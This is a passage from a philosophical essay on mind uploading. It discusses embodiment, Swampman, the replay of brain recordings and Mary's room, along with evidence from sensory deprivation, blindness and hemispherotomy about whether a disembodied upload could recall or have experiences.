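Thompson and Cosmelli also compare a bodiless brain with a stomach outside a body. Even if the stomach went through all its usual internal states, it would not be digesting anything. The comparison works if experiencing is like digesting, which by definition requires something outside the stomach. But the stomach would still be contracting, which requires no food. People who think recollection goes on inside a person, as supporters of the functional view do, will say that recollection is more like contracting.

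### Whether a simulated body would be enough

Linssen and Lemmens (2016), in *Embodiment in Whole-Brain Emulation and its Implications for Death Anxiety*, assume that uploading works and argue that an upload would still need a body. Their evidence is that the brain does not separate thought from sensation and movement. For instance, regions that handle early vision are also active in mental imagery, and the cerebellum, long known for its part in skilled movement, contributes to language and emotion. They add that people understand abstract ideas through physical ones, as when they say that prices are going up or that the past is behind them.

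These findings suggest that an upload needs the parts of the brain that deal with the body. Ada's upload has those parts because the scan copied them. It could use her visual cortex to picture the lake, and it still has the map of her body. The evidence does not show that the upload also needs a body during recall, although those brain regions might work badly after a long time without one.

Linssen and Lemmens think a robot or a simulated body would be enough. People adapt to new bodies quickly. Someone who steers a robot while watching through its camera soon feels present where the robot is, and if an experimenter holds the robot over a cliff, the operator's skin reacts as it would if they were in danger. Delays in the signals, or a mismatch between sight and touch, spoil the effect. A Gizmodo article written with Sandberg's help likewise says that an uploaded mind's body need not be real,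 as long as it performs the critical functions of a physical one.

The two sides nearly agree about simulated bodies. Supporters of the functional view have no objection to one, and the roadmap includes one. Thompson and Cosmelli define a body as something organised like ours, whatever its material. If technicians gave Ada's upload simulated limbs, a simulated heartbeat and a shore to walk along, it would have much of the exchange with a body and a world that supporters of the embodied view say is missing.

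The remaining disagreement is over whether the body can be simulated. Thompson and Cosmelli ask for sensory and motor systems that are "real (synthetic, not virtual)". This is partly because they doubt that any computer could generate the right signals fast enough, a worry that a sufficiently powerful computer would remove. But they also require a system that keeps itself going, and Cosmelli and Thompson had earlier specified that it must regulate the flow of matter and energy through itself. A simulated heart pumps no blood, and if its program fails, the upload may lose the feeling of a heartbeat but will still have the electricity it runs on.

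A robot body would give the upload real contact with the world, but most robots do not maintain themselves as animals do. In *Leaky Levels and the Case for Proper Embodiment*, Stapleton argues that at least some details of our physiology matter fundamentally to cognition and consciousness, and that an artificial system with a mind like ours would need internal as well as external embodiment. On that view, a robot with excellent eyes and hands but nothing like a gut or hormones could still lack something important.

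Whether a simulated body can count thus depends on whether regulating a body is more like calculating or digesting. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, but simulated digestion provides no nourishment. Supporters of the functional view consider experience to be like calculation, while Thompson and Cosmelli consider it to be like digestion, so a better simulated body would not change either side's mind.

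The functional and strict enactive views differ more sharply over the original upload, which has no body of any kind. On the functional view, the upload would feel something when it recalled the swim if Ada's brain would have felt something in the same condition. On the strict enactive view, neither the upload nor the brain would feel anything. Evidence about dreaming, sensory deprivation and isolated brain tissue is therefore relevant to the dispute, though dreamers and volunteers in dark rooms still have living bodies.

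### Swampman and the lake

A different worry would remain even if the upload had a perfect body. Some philosophers think that what a thought is about depends on its history. In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a dead tree in a swamp while he stood nearby. The lightning destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him. The copy, Swampman, goes to Davidson's house, greets his friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that Swampman cannot recognise the friends, because it has never met them, or mean anything by the word "house", because it never learned the word.

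If Davidson is right, the upload's network could match the relevant part of Ben's brain exactly and still contain no memory of Ben's lake. Hauskeller notes that works of art can likewise be indistinguishable as objects and yet be about different things, and he suggests that a copied brain might therefore feel different from the original. This does not follow, because what a thought is about and how it feels may depend on different things. Block, for example, thought that a brain formed by chance could have an experience that felt just like an ordinary person's but did not represent the same things. Cosmelli and Thompson note that almost all philosophers deny that a system's history affects whether it is conscious at all.

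Chalmers admitted that his switching argument could not rule out that a person's history affects how their experience feels, since no switch can change the past. But he found it implausible that someone's birthplace, for example, could affect how red looks to them now without having left a mark on their brain.

The natural reply to the worry about Ben's lake is that copying causally connects the upload's trace to the lake. Swampman resembles Davidson by accident and would have come out the same if Davidson had led a different life, but the upload's trace exists only because Ben swam in that particular lake. Similarly, a photocopy of a letter is about whatever the letter was about, even though the photocopier had no contact with that subject. An invented memory of a swim that matched Ben's by luck would be closer to Swampman's case.

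A schoolchild can think about Lake Baikal after only hearing of it, because what she was told traces back to people who had contact with the lake. This counts against requiring the upload to have dealt with lakes itself, as someone who shares Davidson's view might. That requirement would also have odd results for the memories that came from Ada. If the upload is a new individual, then on its first day it could not think about her house or mean anything by "apple tree", even though it could tell a visitor how to find both. Its directions would be right because Ada had lived there, whereas Swampman's equally good directions to Davidson's house would be right only by luck.

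So the copied memory can be about Ben's lake whether or not the upload feels anything when recalling the lake, just as Ben's diary can be about the lake without feeling anything.

Some philosophers hold that a brain in a vat has true beliefs about its artificial surroundings rather than false ones about a world outside. If they are right, an upload that spent fifty years beside simulated water might come to mean simulated water by "lake", while Ben's trace would still derive from a real lake. If the upload then said that the lake in its memory was colder than the lake outside its window, it would be comparing water with part of a program, perhaps without realising it.

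## Whether recalling or replaying a record gives the experience itself

Suppose for now that Ada's upload is conscious, despite having no body. It already holds Ben's memory trace and his recording, and technicians could also show it his diary or a video. The upload's experience would depend on which of these it received.

### A diary, a recording and a trace

The upload has no eyes, so to let it read Ben's diary, the technicians would have to send it the signals that a printed page would have caused in Ada's optic nerves. If that worked, the upload would have the experience of reading, and it might picture a lake from what Ada remembered of water. A video would show it the real colour of the water and give it the experience of watching a screen, but neither the diary nor the video would make it feel cold.

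If the upload's network could use the recording, the upload would seem to itself to be in the water now, with the cold at its neck. It might even notice a heron that flew past while Ben was watching the buoy.

The upload would have no control over this swim. A brain normally compensates for the movements it has commanded, which is why a room stays still when you glance across it but seems to jump when you press gently on the side of your eyeball. The file records how Ben's glances changed his view, but not the commands that moved his eyes. So the upload might see the lake lurch whenever Ben looked at the jetty, and feel arms move without having moved them. If it tried to turn back, it would still receive the signals of a man swimming out. Technicians could also record Ben's motor commands and feed them in, but the upload might then feel as if it were choosing things it had not chosen.

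Recalling the cold swim would be fainter, but the upload could linger on the first step into the water, skip to the shore or stop. Recall resembles imagining in this way. According to *Replaying the Movie in Your Mind* (2026), a study of people watching and recalling film clips, seeing and imagining use many of the same visual, parietal and frontal regions, but during imagining, influences from higher regions are stronger and no signals arrive from the eyes. *Seeing Without Seeing* (2026), a review of attempts to reconstruct mental images from brain activity, adds that imagining reactivates the early visual areas only weakly and coarsely, but recovers more of the original pattern in higher areas. Mental images also take longer to form and are less precise.

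Recall still preserves a good deal of the original experience. A model fitted to people's brain responses to pictures they saw can identify which of thousands of candidate pictures someone is recalling, using activity in early visual areas alone. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (2025) describes a 2019 experiment in which researchers used a program trained to reconstruct pictures people were looking at to reconstruct pictures they only imagined. The reconstructions roughly matched the originals for simple shapes, and less well for complex images.

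In recalling the swim, the upload would therefore probably picture a jetty, a grey surface and a waving figure, but few of the ripples. These studies concern sight, but recalled cold is faint too, since people can lie in a warm bed and remember an icy lake without shivering. Some people cannot form mental images at all. If Ada was one of them, her upload might recall the order of events in Ben's swim without picturing them.

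### Replaying a whole brain

Ben's recording leaves out his thoughts and his fear because it covers only his sensory nerves. Technicians might hope to capture everything by recording every neuron in his brain. Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2022), in *Does brain activity cause consciousness?*, asked whether replaying such a recording would produce any experience. They were revisiting Arnold Zuboff's 1981 story *The Story of a Brain*, in which a man's friends keep his brain working without a body. The friends believe the right neural activity is enough to give him an experience of a pond.

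In the newer thought experiment, a woman sees a green light and presses a button, while equipment records every electrical pulse from every neuron in her brain. The researchers then play the recording back in three steps:

1. The equipment forces each neuron to fire exactly as it did before, overriding anything the other neurons send it. With no green light present, the woman's finger presses the button again.
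2. The researchers block every synapse, so no neuron can affect another. The firing does not change, because the equipment controls it.
3. Surgeons remove her visual cortex, and the replay continues in both pieces. With enough further cuts, they could scatter her neurons as widely as they liked.

If the woman sees green at the first step, we have to explain why she later stops seeing it, or accept that scattered neurons can see green. The alternative is that she sees nothing at the first step, which would mean that exactly the same firing can occur with or without an experience.

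Supporters of the functional view can deny that a replay produces the experience. They think experience depends on how each part of the system would respond to the others, and the replay removes those relations. Similarly, someone who repeats an old chess game from a list of its moves is not playing chess, even though the moves are the same.

*Does neural computation feel like something?* (2025), a follow-up by the same researchers, complicates this answer. It describes a simulation of a very small brain, with five cortical neurons and two input nodes, and a replay device that intervened only when a neuron strayed from the recording. When the brain was shown a green light during a replay of its own response to green, the device had nothing to correct and injected no current, so the neurons affected one another as usual. But the device would have prevented any response except the one to green.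 If experience depends on what a system could have done, switching on the device might weaken or abolish the experience even though the device never intervenes.

A supporter of the functional view might reply that the neurons keep their own tendencies while the device stands ready to override them, just as a glass packed in foam is still fragile although it will not break. This reply depends on the device being separate from the system, whereas *Does neural computation feel like something?* treats it as part of the system. Separating them seems reasonable, but the functional view does not by itself determine where a system ends.

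Ben's recorded swim avoids the problem because it is replayed at the input. The researchers compare this kind of replay with wearing glasses that turn everything green, which fix what reaches the brain but let the brain respond in its own way. Ada's upload would also respond to Ben's file in its own way, so the functional view predicts that it would feel something. A whole-brain recording of Ben wouldn't work in Ada's upload, because her network doesn't have Ben's neurons. Technicians could play that recording only in a copy of Ben's brain, and any experience would occur there.

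### What a memory of cold can teach

Ada had felt cold water when she washed. We can test whether a record could teach an upload what cold is like by imagining a different Ada, who was born with no sense of temperature and learned everything science could tell her about it. She resembles Mary, a scientist in a 1982 thought experiment by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary grows up in a black-and-white room and learns every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white television. When she leaves and sees a red rose, she seems to learn what it is like to see red. Jackson concluded that the physical facts leave something out.

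David Lewis denied that Mary had been missing any information. In his *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), he considered people who have never tasted Vegemite, a yeast spread. He argued that tasting it gives them the ability to recognise the taste again, imagine it, and predict whether they would want a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. Lewis compared this to a machine that stores facts and also makes a template of each pattern it encounters. If the machine had a full description of a pattern but no template for it, it would lack an ability but no information. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Knowledge Argument Against Physicalism* lists nine controversial assumptions behind Jackson's argument, including that Mary gains information rather than an ability.

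Lewis also allowed that people might learn what something is like in another way. He presented his opponents as saying that nobody can know the taste of Vegemite without tasting it, unless someone artificially produces the experience or "counterfeit traces of it". In *What Experience Teaches*, Lewis (1988) again defended the view that this knowledge is an ability, and he accepted that neurosurgery or magic could in principle supply it. This fits his theory, since a template is equally useful however it got there. If Ben's trace works in the new network, it could serve as the upload's template for cold.

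Daniel Dennett imagined a robot, RoboMary, who performs a similar operation on herself. Her colour vision is locked to shades of grey. She looks at a ripe tomato and notes every change this causes in her, which Dennett calls state A. She then builds a model of herself without the lock, works out what state the tomato would have put her in (state B), and adjusts herself until she is in it. State B is the state that an experience of red would have caused, not the experience itself. Dennett thought that by entering it RoboMary would come to know what seeing red is like.

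Alter, in *Phenomenal Knowledge Without Experience*, objects that RoboMary cheats, because Jackson's argument concerns what Mary could deduce from the physical facts, and RoboMary instead uses those facts to build something. Alter compares her to a person who learns the sum of a trapezoid's angles from a device that puts her brain in the right state. That person knows the answer but hasn't proved it from Euclid's axioms. Michael Beaton, in *What RoboDennett still doesn't know* (2005), thinks the problem depends on a deeper question, whether Dennett is right that there is "no fact of the matter" about what subjective experience consists in.

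Cheating doesn't matter in the upload's case, because the upload doesn't have to deduce anything. Alter accepts that RoboMary ends up knowing what red is like, but calls her knowledge "unearned". He says the same of Swamp Mary. A lightning bolt happens to put her brain into the state that seeing a rose would have left it in. Pete Mandik calls such knowledge "deviant". On this view, the upload of the Ada who never felt temperature could know what cold is like as soon as technicians installed Ben's trace. It would know this before recalling the swim, just as people know what coffee tastes like while thinking about something else.

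Once the upload recalled the swim, it would have an experience of its own. *Mary and the Black And White Memory Implant*, a post on the forum LessWrong, imagines giving Mary a false memory of a trip outside. The writer suggests that if she knew the memory was false, it would be just one more piece of information. A commenter replies that she could still picture red and dream in it, and that recalling an experience is itself an experience. The commenter seems to be right, since an upload that learned the cold had been Ben's could still imagine cold.

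Grzankowski and Tye argue for a stricter requirement in *What Acquaintance Teaches*, that Mary can know what red is like only if her knowledge is suitably related to her own acquaintance with red. By that standard, the upload would not know what cold was like while Ben's trace was unused. Recalling it for the first time might provide that acquaintance, if a faint memory of cold is enough. In *Knowing What It Is Like*, Cath (2024) describes a tension between the plausible ideas that this knowledge requires having had the experience and that it requires knowing an answer to the question "What is it like?" An unused trace might give the upload the answer without the experience.

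If an upload is a new individual, it has never seen or tasted anything on its first day. Under the stricter requirement, it would therefore not know what seeing red or tasting coffee is like, even if it recognised both immediately. This is hard to believe, which is a good reason to side with Lewis and Alter. Someone who thinks the upload is Ada avoids the difficulty, because Ada saw red and drank coffee.

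### Whether an experience can change owners

Even if the upload can learn what cold is like from Ben's trace, it may be unable to have Ben's experience. One person can give a coat to another, but P. F. Strawson's *Individuals* (1959) argues that experiences have a "logically non-transferable kind of ownership". *Topics in Philosophy of Mind* (2003), a course handout from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, explains his reason, which is that we can refer to a particular headache only as the headache of some particular person, so nobody else could have had it.

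Some philosophers draw the opposite conclusion, that experiences have no owners at all. They think a person can own only what could have belonged to someone else, and that experiences merely depend on particular bodies. Strawson answered that these philosophers must start by saying that all *my* experiences depend on this body, which uses the idea of ownership they reject. The handout suggests that they could say "these experiences" instead.

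The author also has a good objection to Strawson's own argument. Even if we could identify a place only by naming the object that occupies it, a different object might still have occupied that place. Likewise, even if we have to identify an experience by naming its owner, it does not follow that nobody else could have had it.

Experiences happen at particular times. Ben's swim happened one morning, and the replay happens years later in a computer. Even Ben would have a second experience if he sat through the replay, just as an orchestra that plays a symphony twice gives two performances. The replay is therefore a new experience, and it belongs to the upload in the ordinary sense that the upload undergoes it.

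Two separate experiences can feel alike, so the upload might have one that felt just as Ben's did. The argument that a silicon copy of a brain would feel the same as the original does not guarantee this, because Ada's brain was never organised like Ben's. Özkural goes further, saying that one person's neural code would be "random" to another. He relies on a 2001 study of neurons in the visual systems of flies, but it found features that individuals shared as well as features that differed, so it is weak evidence that Ben's signals would mean nothing to Ada's brain. Technicians would still have to match the roughly one million fibres in each of Ben's optic nerves to Ada's.

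Even then, a different mind would interpret the signals. A replay might come closer to how the water felt on Ben's skin, and recall might come closer to what the swim meant to him, but neither would likely match his experience exactly.

Ben would face a milder version of this problem himself. If he had lost his fear of deep water by sixty, the replay might bore him even though the swim had terrified him. The replay would still be the experience of whoever undergoes it, but such a mismatch limits what the upload can learn about Ben.

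### A mind built from records alone

Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, considers what he calls reconstructive uploading, which uses records to create a mind instead of giving them to an existing one. The records might include brain scans, medical data, genetic material, audio and video, the person's writings and what other people say about them. Since human brains are broadly alike, he thinks a superintelligent AI with enough of these records might be able to reconstruct something close to a functional copy of the person.

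Chalmers asks whether a copy of Einstein made this way would be Einstein. On an optimistic view, Einstein would have woken from a long coma, while on a pessimistic view he would still be dead and something like him would exist. Chalmers is not sure, but leans towards optimism about uploading that destroys the brain. In a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that a person would survive teletransportation with new matter, and 31% thought the person would die.

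Suppose nobody had scanned Ada, and an AI rebuilt her from her letters, some home videos and her cousin's stories. The rebuilt Ada might seem to remember falling out of the apple tree, and if she was conscious, recalling the fall would itself be an experience. But the AI would have had to guess details such as which branch broke or what the original Ada thought as she fell, unless the records showed them. Many possible minds would fit the same records, including some that were secretly terrified of the tree and some that were not, and the rebuilt Ada could not tell by introspection whether the AI had chosen correctly.

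More detailed records would leave fewer possibilities, and a complete brain scan might leave almost none. Chalmers notes that reconstruction in that case differs little from ordinary uploading after a delay.

### What would settle the question

Researchers could test some of this on an upload, because they could read every part of its network as it ran. They could copy the upload of the Ada who never felt temperature twice, then give one copy Ben's trace and the other only his diary. If they then sent both copies warm and cold signals without saying which were which, only the copy with the trace should recognise the cold. This result would be good evidence that a trace can supply the abilities Lewis described, provided the network could process temperature at all.

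Researchers could let an upload swim in a simulated lake and record its sensory input and network activity. Later they could replay the input, and on another day ask the upload to recall the swim, then measure how much of the original activity came back each time. If they also scanned Ben and played his file to his upload and to Ada's, they could see how much of his experience had depended on the signals and how much on Ben.

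These results would not show directly what either upload felt because, as Chalmers points out, nobody has a "consciousness meter". If the functional view is right, a close enough match in organisation and activity would mean a match in experience. If Dennett is right that there is no further fact about what an experience consists in, the tests could in principle reveal everything there was to know. Someone who rejects both views could accept every result and still doubt that the upload had felt the cold.

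## What happens to minds cut off from their senses

Without a camera, a microphone or a simulated body, Ada's upload would receive nothing from outside except what technicians played into it. Nobody can study a mind in exactly that condition. But psychologists have shut students in featureless rooms and blindfolded volunteers for days, and neurologists have followed patients whose eyes or nerves stopped working. Surgeons have disconnected half of a child's brain and left it alive in the skull. We can learn something from these cases about whether experience continues without input and whether visual memories last.

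### The McGill cubicle

In 1951 the psychologist Donald Hebb, of McGill University in Montreal, received a grant from the Defense Research Board of Canada to study monotony, as Scientific American later recounted. The problem was partly practical, since people who watched an unchanging radar screen for hours often missed a strange blip when one appeared, according to Time's *Twilight of the Brain*. Three members of Hebb's group, Bexton, Heron and Scott, published the best-known results in 1954.

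Doane (1955), in *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation*, used almost the same arrangement to study vision more closely. Each student lay on a comfortable bed in a small cubicle lined with white cloth, where a lamp burned day and night. A translucent mask let him see light but no shapes. He wore cotton gloves and cardboard cuffs that reached from his elbows past his fingertips, and the hum of fans covered most other sounds. He sat up for meals and went to the toilet when necessary. Students earned twenty dollars a day and agreed to stay for three to six days, but could leave if they found it intolerable.

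Nine of the 13 students in Doane's main group hallucinated. Of 29 students in the earlier experiments, 18 gave a definite time when their visions began, seven were unsure when they began or whether they had been awake, and four were confident that they had not hallucinated. On average, visions began after a little over 30 hours in both sets of experiments, but one student saw something within half an hour and another only after 85 hours.

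The visions tended to begin as spots or streaks of light. Some developed into patterns like wallpaper, then into objects, and occasionally into whole scenes with people in them. Students said the images appeared in front of their eyes, not in their imagination, and a few could see more of a scene by moving their eyes, as if it were a real picture. The students had little control over what they saw. When an experimenter asked one to see a bottle of beer, he saw an empty bottle upside down.

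Doane also found that light mattered. When he put five hallucinating students in complete darkness, their visions grew more vivid for a few minutes, but within two hours they had disappeared in three students and greatly faded in the other two. He kept two more students in darkness for nearly the whole experiment, and both reported hallucinations almost as soon as he gave them the translucent mask. A meaningless signal may therefore disturb the visual system more than no signal at all. Engineers who left an upload without eyes would have to choose between sending noise and sending nothing to its optic nerve inputs, and the two might feel quite different.

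The effects continued after the mask came off. Floorboards seemed to bend into a ridge or a hollow, and objects seemed to approach or withdraw as the students moved. Most of this passed within twenty minutes. If technicians gave a camera to a long-isolated upload, they might have to wait a while before trusting its description of the room.

### The panic button

Other laboratories did not always find such strong effects. In *Perceptual Isolation and Schizophrenia*, Lawes contrasts the McGill results with those of Vernon and colleagues at Princeton, who in 1956 found almost no disturbance under very carefully controlled conditions.

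One possible reason is that volunteers try to be helpful. Orne (1966), in *Demand Characteristics and the Set to Cooperate*, argued that they work out what an experimenter hopes to find and behave accordingly. He and Karl Scheibe had tested this in 1964 without sensory deprivation. They screened ten people for physical and emotional disorders, had them sign a release form, and showed them a red "panic button" to press if they could not stand any more. They then locked each person in a well-lit cubicle for four hours with a comfortable chair, a desk, food, water and some sums to do. A control group spent four hours in the same conditions, but without the screening, the form or the button. Tests afterwards showed differences between the groups similar to those that other researchers had attributed to sensory deprivation. The people with the button also reported many more hallucinations, according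 to Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009).

Orne added that real deprivation might still have real effects. His criticism applies to McGill, where Doane showed volunteers the apparatus beforehand, turned away anyone who doubted that he could bear it, and told the rest to report any "visual images". Expectation probably increased the number of reports. It explains less well why the visions took more than a day to appear, or why they faded in the dark. A student trying to please is unlikely to have guessed that fading was the right response.

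Researchers have since found effects after much shorter periods. In the 15-minute study that Mind Hacks describes, people already prone to hallucinations reported more distortions of perception than others did. That study also had a panic button. *Neurophenomenology of induced and natural synaesthesia* describes an experiment by Nair and Brang in which sounds made 57% of sighted people see flashes or patterns after five minutes without sight. *Compensatory plasticity*, a review of how brains adapt to blindness, reports that after 45 minutes without light, weaker magnetic pulses to the head are enough to make people see flashes. Suggestion is a less likely cause of that change, because few volunteers would know whether to expect flashes from weaker pulses or only from stronger ones.

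### Five days in a blindfold

Merabet, Maguire and colleagues (2004), in *Visual Hallucinations During Prolonged Blindfolding in Sighted Subjects*, deprived thirteen healthy adults of sight alone for five days. The participants wore blindfolds that shut out all light and contained photographic paper that would have revealed any peeking. They dressed themselves, listened to music and went for walks, and seven of them spent hours each day learning Braille. Each carried a cassette recorder for noting thoughts and perceptions, but nobody prompted them to describe what they saw or told them why they were making the recordings.

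Ten of the 13 blindfolded people hallucinated, generally after the first day. None of the 18 people without blindfolds did. This is better evidence than the McGill reports, but expectation could still have contributed, since people knew they were wearing a blindfold and the researchers had asked them to report anything unusual. The result also shows that complete darkness does not prevent hallucinations, whatever its effect on Doane's students.

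Many of the visions matched what the person was doing. A woman standing in front of what she knew was a mirror saw a green face with big eyes. Another felt she could see the pitcher she was pouring water from. A man taking a walk saw rows of dirt and mounds of pebbles with a stream between them, and had trouble walking because of the obstacles. The visual system seems to have used touch, movement and expectation to construct what ought to have been there. The hallucinations never came during Braille lessons or brain scans, so a demanding task may prevent them.

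The subjects said that what they saw was always new and had no connection with their past. Yet the raw material probably comes from earlier seeing, because, as Merabet and colleagues note, there are no reports of visual hallucinations in people blind from birth. Ada's upload would have decades of her seeing and Ben's grey water to draw on, and could easily produce a lake that neither of them ever visited. It would later remember seeing that lake, and the memory would be of a real experience, its own hallucination. But if it forgot where the scene came from, it might attribute the lake to Ben, and only the technicians' records could correct the mistake.

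In *Graphical illustration and functional neuroimaging of visual hallucinations during prolonged blindfolding*, Sireteanu, Oertel and colleagues (2008) studied a healthy 37-year-old woman who developed hallucinations during three weeks in a blindfold. The brain also starts to use its idle visual areas for other work, such as processing touch. *Rapid and Reversible Recruitment of Early Visual Cortex for Touch* describes this happening in volunteers who wore blindfolds for five days, and reversing after they took them off. In an upload with no senses at all, touch could not take over the visual areas, and nobody knows what would.

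### Phantom sights and phantom limbs

For some people the loss is permanent. In 1760 the Swiss naturalist Charles Bonnet described his grandfather, Charles Lullin, a magistrate of 89 who began to see men, women, birds and buildings after a cataract operation, and knew that none of them were there. The case, retold in the 2026 review *Beyond Hyperexcitability*, gave Charles Bonnet syndrome its name. Doctors use the term for visual hallucinations that follow loss of sight in people who are otherwise mentally well. About a fifth of people with moderate to severe visual impairment can expect to have them, according to *Understanding healthcare accessibility for military veterans living with Charles Bonnet Syndrome*. *The Charles Bonnet syndrome* (1991), an analysis of 64 published cases, found that episodes lasted from a few seconds to most of a day and recurred over days to years.

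The usual explanation for hallucinations after sight loss is that the visual cortex becomes overexcitable without input from the eyes and begins to fire spontaneously. Brain scans give this some support. *Visual cortical activity in Charles Bonnet syndrome*, which reports a 2025 test of the idea, cites earlier work in which particular visual areas became active during and just before a hallucination, and those areas corresponded to what the person saw. Weizmann USA reports another study in which five people who had lost their sight described their hallucinations while in a scanner. The researchers then made films from the descriptions and showed them to sighted people for comparison. It is still unexplained why most people who lose their sight don't have such hallucinations.

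These patients are awake and sane, what they see does not come from their eyes, and they have no particular reason to please an experimenter. Their testimony is strong evidence that a brain can produce visual experience without a matching visual signal, at least while the rest of the body and the other senses keep working.

Touch behaves similarly. Doane cites a survey of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of cases involved some sensation of the missing part. Patients may still feel a ring on an absent finger. In some, the phantom shrinks over time until it disappears. Another report he cites, on 24 children, found no phantoms after amputations before the age of six, which suggests that a phantom develops only after long use of the limb. Ada had a whole body all her life, and the scan copied her brain's map of it. Her upload might therefore begin with a phantom of her whole body, including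 the watch on its wrist, rather than feel bodiless.

### Whether remembered sights fade

If the upload never saw again, would its memories of Ada's childhood keep their colours? The nearest comparison is people who go blind as adults. Bayne, Seth and Massimini state in *Are There Islands of Awareness?* that such people keep the capacity for visual imagery, visual dreams and vivid hallucinations. In the 1880s, Joseph Jastrow questioned blind people about their dreams and found that those who had lost their sight after about the age of seven generally still dreamed in pictures, while those blinded before five did not.

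The ability to picture things can survive while particular images fade, and people differ greatly in this. The theologian John Hull lost the last of his sight in his forties. Over the next few years, as he described in his memoir *Touching the Rock*, he lost the ability to picture even the faces of people he loved. The Australian psychologist Zoltan Torey, blinded in an accident at 21, resolved to keep his visual imagination and exercised it constantly. Decades later he could picture the roof of his house well enough to replace its guttering himself.

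Two memoirs can't establish a rule, and Torey may have had unusually strong imagery to begin with. But if practice made the difference, then visual memories need to be used, and fresh input is only the most common way that happens. Losing a memory is also different from losing the ability to picture what it contains. Hull, for example, still knew whom he had married and where they had lived.

The brain's visual areas change after late blindness, although *Compensatory plasticity* reports that they reorganise less than in people blind from early childhood. These areas may keep their connection with seeing. *Recruitment of Occipital Cortex during Sensory Substitution Training Linked to Subjective Experience* reports on 18 blind people who trained with a device that replaces sight with another sense. It links the experience of "seeing" during the training to activity at the back of the brain,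 where the visual cortex lies.

An upload could be worse off than Hull or better off than Torey. It would have lost every sense at once, so no voice or smell would prompt it to recall a face. But technicians could replay recordings to it, or keep the original scan and restore whatever had faded. They could also stop its synapses from changing. This would preserve everything it held, including the trace of Ben's swim, but would also prevent it from forming lasting new memories in the ordinary way.

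### Dreams, ketamine and paralysis

Dreaming gives everyone some experience of a mind that runs with little sensory input. Bayne and colleagues explain that during a dream, chemical changes in the brain keep most sensory signals from reaching the cortex and inhibit the neurons that move the body. A sleeper in a quiet bedroom may still dream of arguing with a dead uncle on a train. Dreams are usually more complex than the visions of blindfolded people, which Merabet and colleagues found tended to be static and lack a story.

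Ketamine, an anaesthetic, cuts the mind off from the senses more thoroughly. At certain doses it blocks signals from both inside and outside the body, which allows surgeons to operate, yet some patients have vivid and even terrifying experiences. Severe Guillain-Barré syndrome does the same through inflammation that damages the nerves. A patient may lose all movement and most sensation, and appear brain-dead. Some who recover say they were intensely conscious at the time, though in an altered state. Bayne and colleagues also mention a patient who remained conscious throughout, although several conditions had together cut off sight, hearing, touch and all movement.

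Evidence from brain stimulation suggests that people do not invent these experiences as they come round, as a sceptic could claim. Researchers can deliver a magnetic pulse to the cortex and measure how complex the response is, a score they call the perturbational complexity index. In people who later report having dreamed, under ketamine or in sleep, the response is complex, as it is in people who are awake, so something like waking activity was going on at the time. The dreamer still has a body, however, and her brainstem regulates her breathing and heartbeat. Someone who holds the embodied view can therefore accept that experience survives without sensation and still deny that it survives without a body to regulate.

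### Islands of awareness

In 2020 Bayne and colleagues asked whether there could be consciousness with no connection to a body or a world at all. They called such a case an island of awareness, a stream of experience that no sensory signal shapes and no movement can express. They had three candidates:

- **A brain outside the body.** In 2019 researchers took pigs' brains up to four hours after death, pumped a nourishing solution through them, and restored circulation and some cell functions for several hours. They saw no organised activity across the brain, but the solution contained a drug that suppresses neural activity, so the result leaves open what would have happened without it.
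- **A cerebral organoid.** This is a small structure, grown from stem cells, that resembles parts of a developing brain. It has never had a body or a world, so if one were conscious, a history of interaction with the world could not be necessary for consciousness.
- **A disconnected hemisphere.** In an operation called hemispherotomy, surgeons treat severe epilepsy by cutting the connections of the damaged half of a child's brain. They leave the tissue in place with its blood supply.

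If any of the three turned out to be conscious, the claim that experience requires continuing exchange with the world would be false. This is hard to test because an island cannot report anything. Bayne and colleagues proposed measures of complexity such as the pulse test, but conceded that thresholds set on ordinary brains might mislead in strange ones. Cecconi, Laureys and Annen took up this weakness in *Islands of Awareness or Cortical Complexity?*, noting that researchers validated the measures against familiar signs of consciousness, none of which an island shows.

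### The sleeping hemisphere

Early brain scans of disconnected hemispheres gave ambiguous evidence of consciousness. Blauwblomme, Demertzi and colleagues (2020), in *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness*, found that networks of coordinated activity had survived in two children. A computer classified the pattern of activity with those of patients in a minimally conscious state. A larger study also found the networks intact and raised the possibility of dreamlike experience. But such networks can persist in coma and under anaesthesia, so their presence is only weak evidence that a hemisphere is conscious.

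Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, measured electrical activity instead. They compared recordings of ten awake children from before surgery and from seven months to almost three years after it. The surgery disconnected an entire hemisphere in seven children and a large part of one in the other three. In every child, activity in the isolated cortex shifted from fast rhythms towards slow ones, and large waves appeared at fewer than two per second. On a measure of this shift, the isolated side fell between the levels found in 44 healthy children during the two deepest stages of non-REM sleep, while the other side stayed in the waking range.

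The measure also tracks consciousness correctly in ketamine dreams and in paralysed patients who are awake, so it does not simply register that a brain is cut off. That makes the result fairly strong, though not conclusive, evidence against a rich inner life in the isolated hemisphere. Colombo and colleagues cite a survey in which people reported no experience in about 70% of cases during the deepest stage of sleep, and something in the rest. Children with Angelman syndrome, a genetic condition, are conscious despite prominent slow waves. The isolated tissue was also diseased before the operation, and electrodes on the scalp can miss a small region that behaves differently from its surroundings.

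For an upload, the cause of the slow waves matters more than the waves. The operation also cut the healthy hemisphere's links with the isolated one, yet the healthy hemisphere stayed awake. Unlike the isolated hemisphere, it still received signals from the thalamus and brainstem, which normally rouse the cortex. Doane describes old experiments on cats that suggest the same cause. Cutting through the brainstem put a cat's brain into a state like deep sleep, but damaging the sensory pathways while sparing the arousal system did not make the animals similarly drowsy.

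So if the emulation includes Ada's brainstem and thalamus, the lack of signals from her sensory nerves is no reason to expect the upload to fall into permanent sleep. An emulation of her cortex alone very well might. Engineers could try to supply the missing arousal artificially, but whether that would work depends on a question Bayne and colleagues leave open. Another source of arousal could replace the brainstem and thalamus if they only switch the cortex on, but engineers would have to model them too if their activity is part of consciousness itself.

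### Longer than anyone has stayed in the dark

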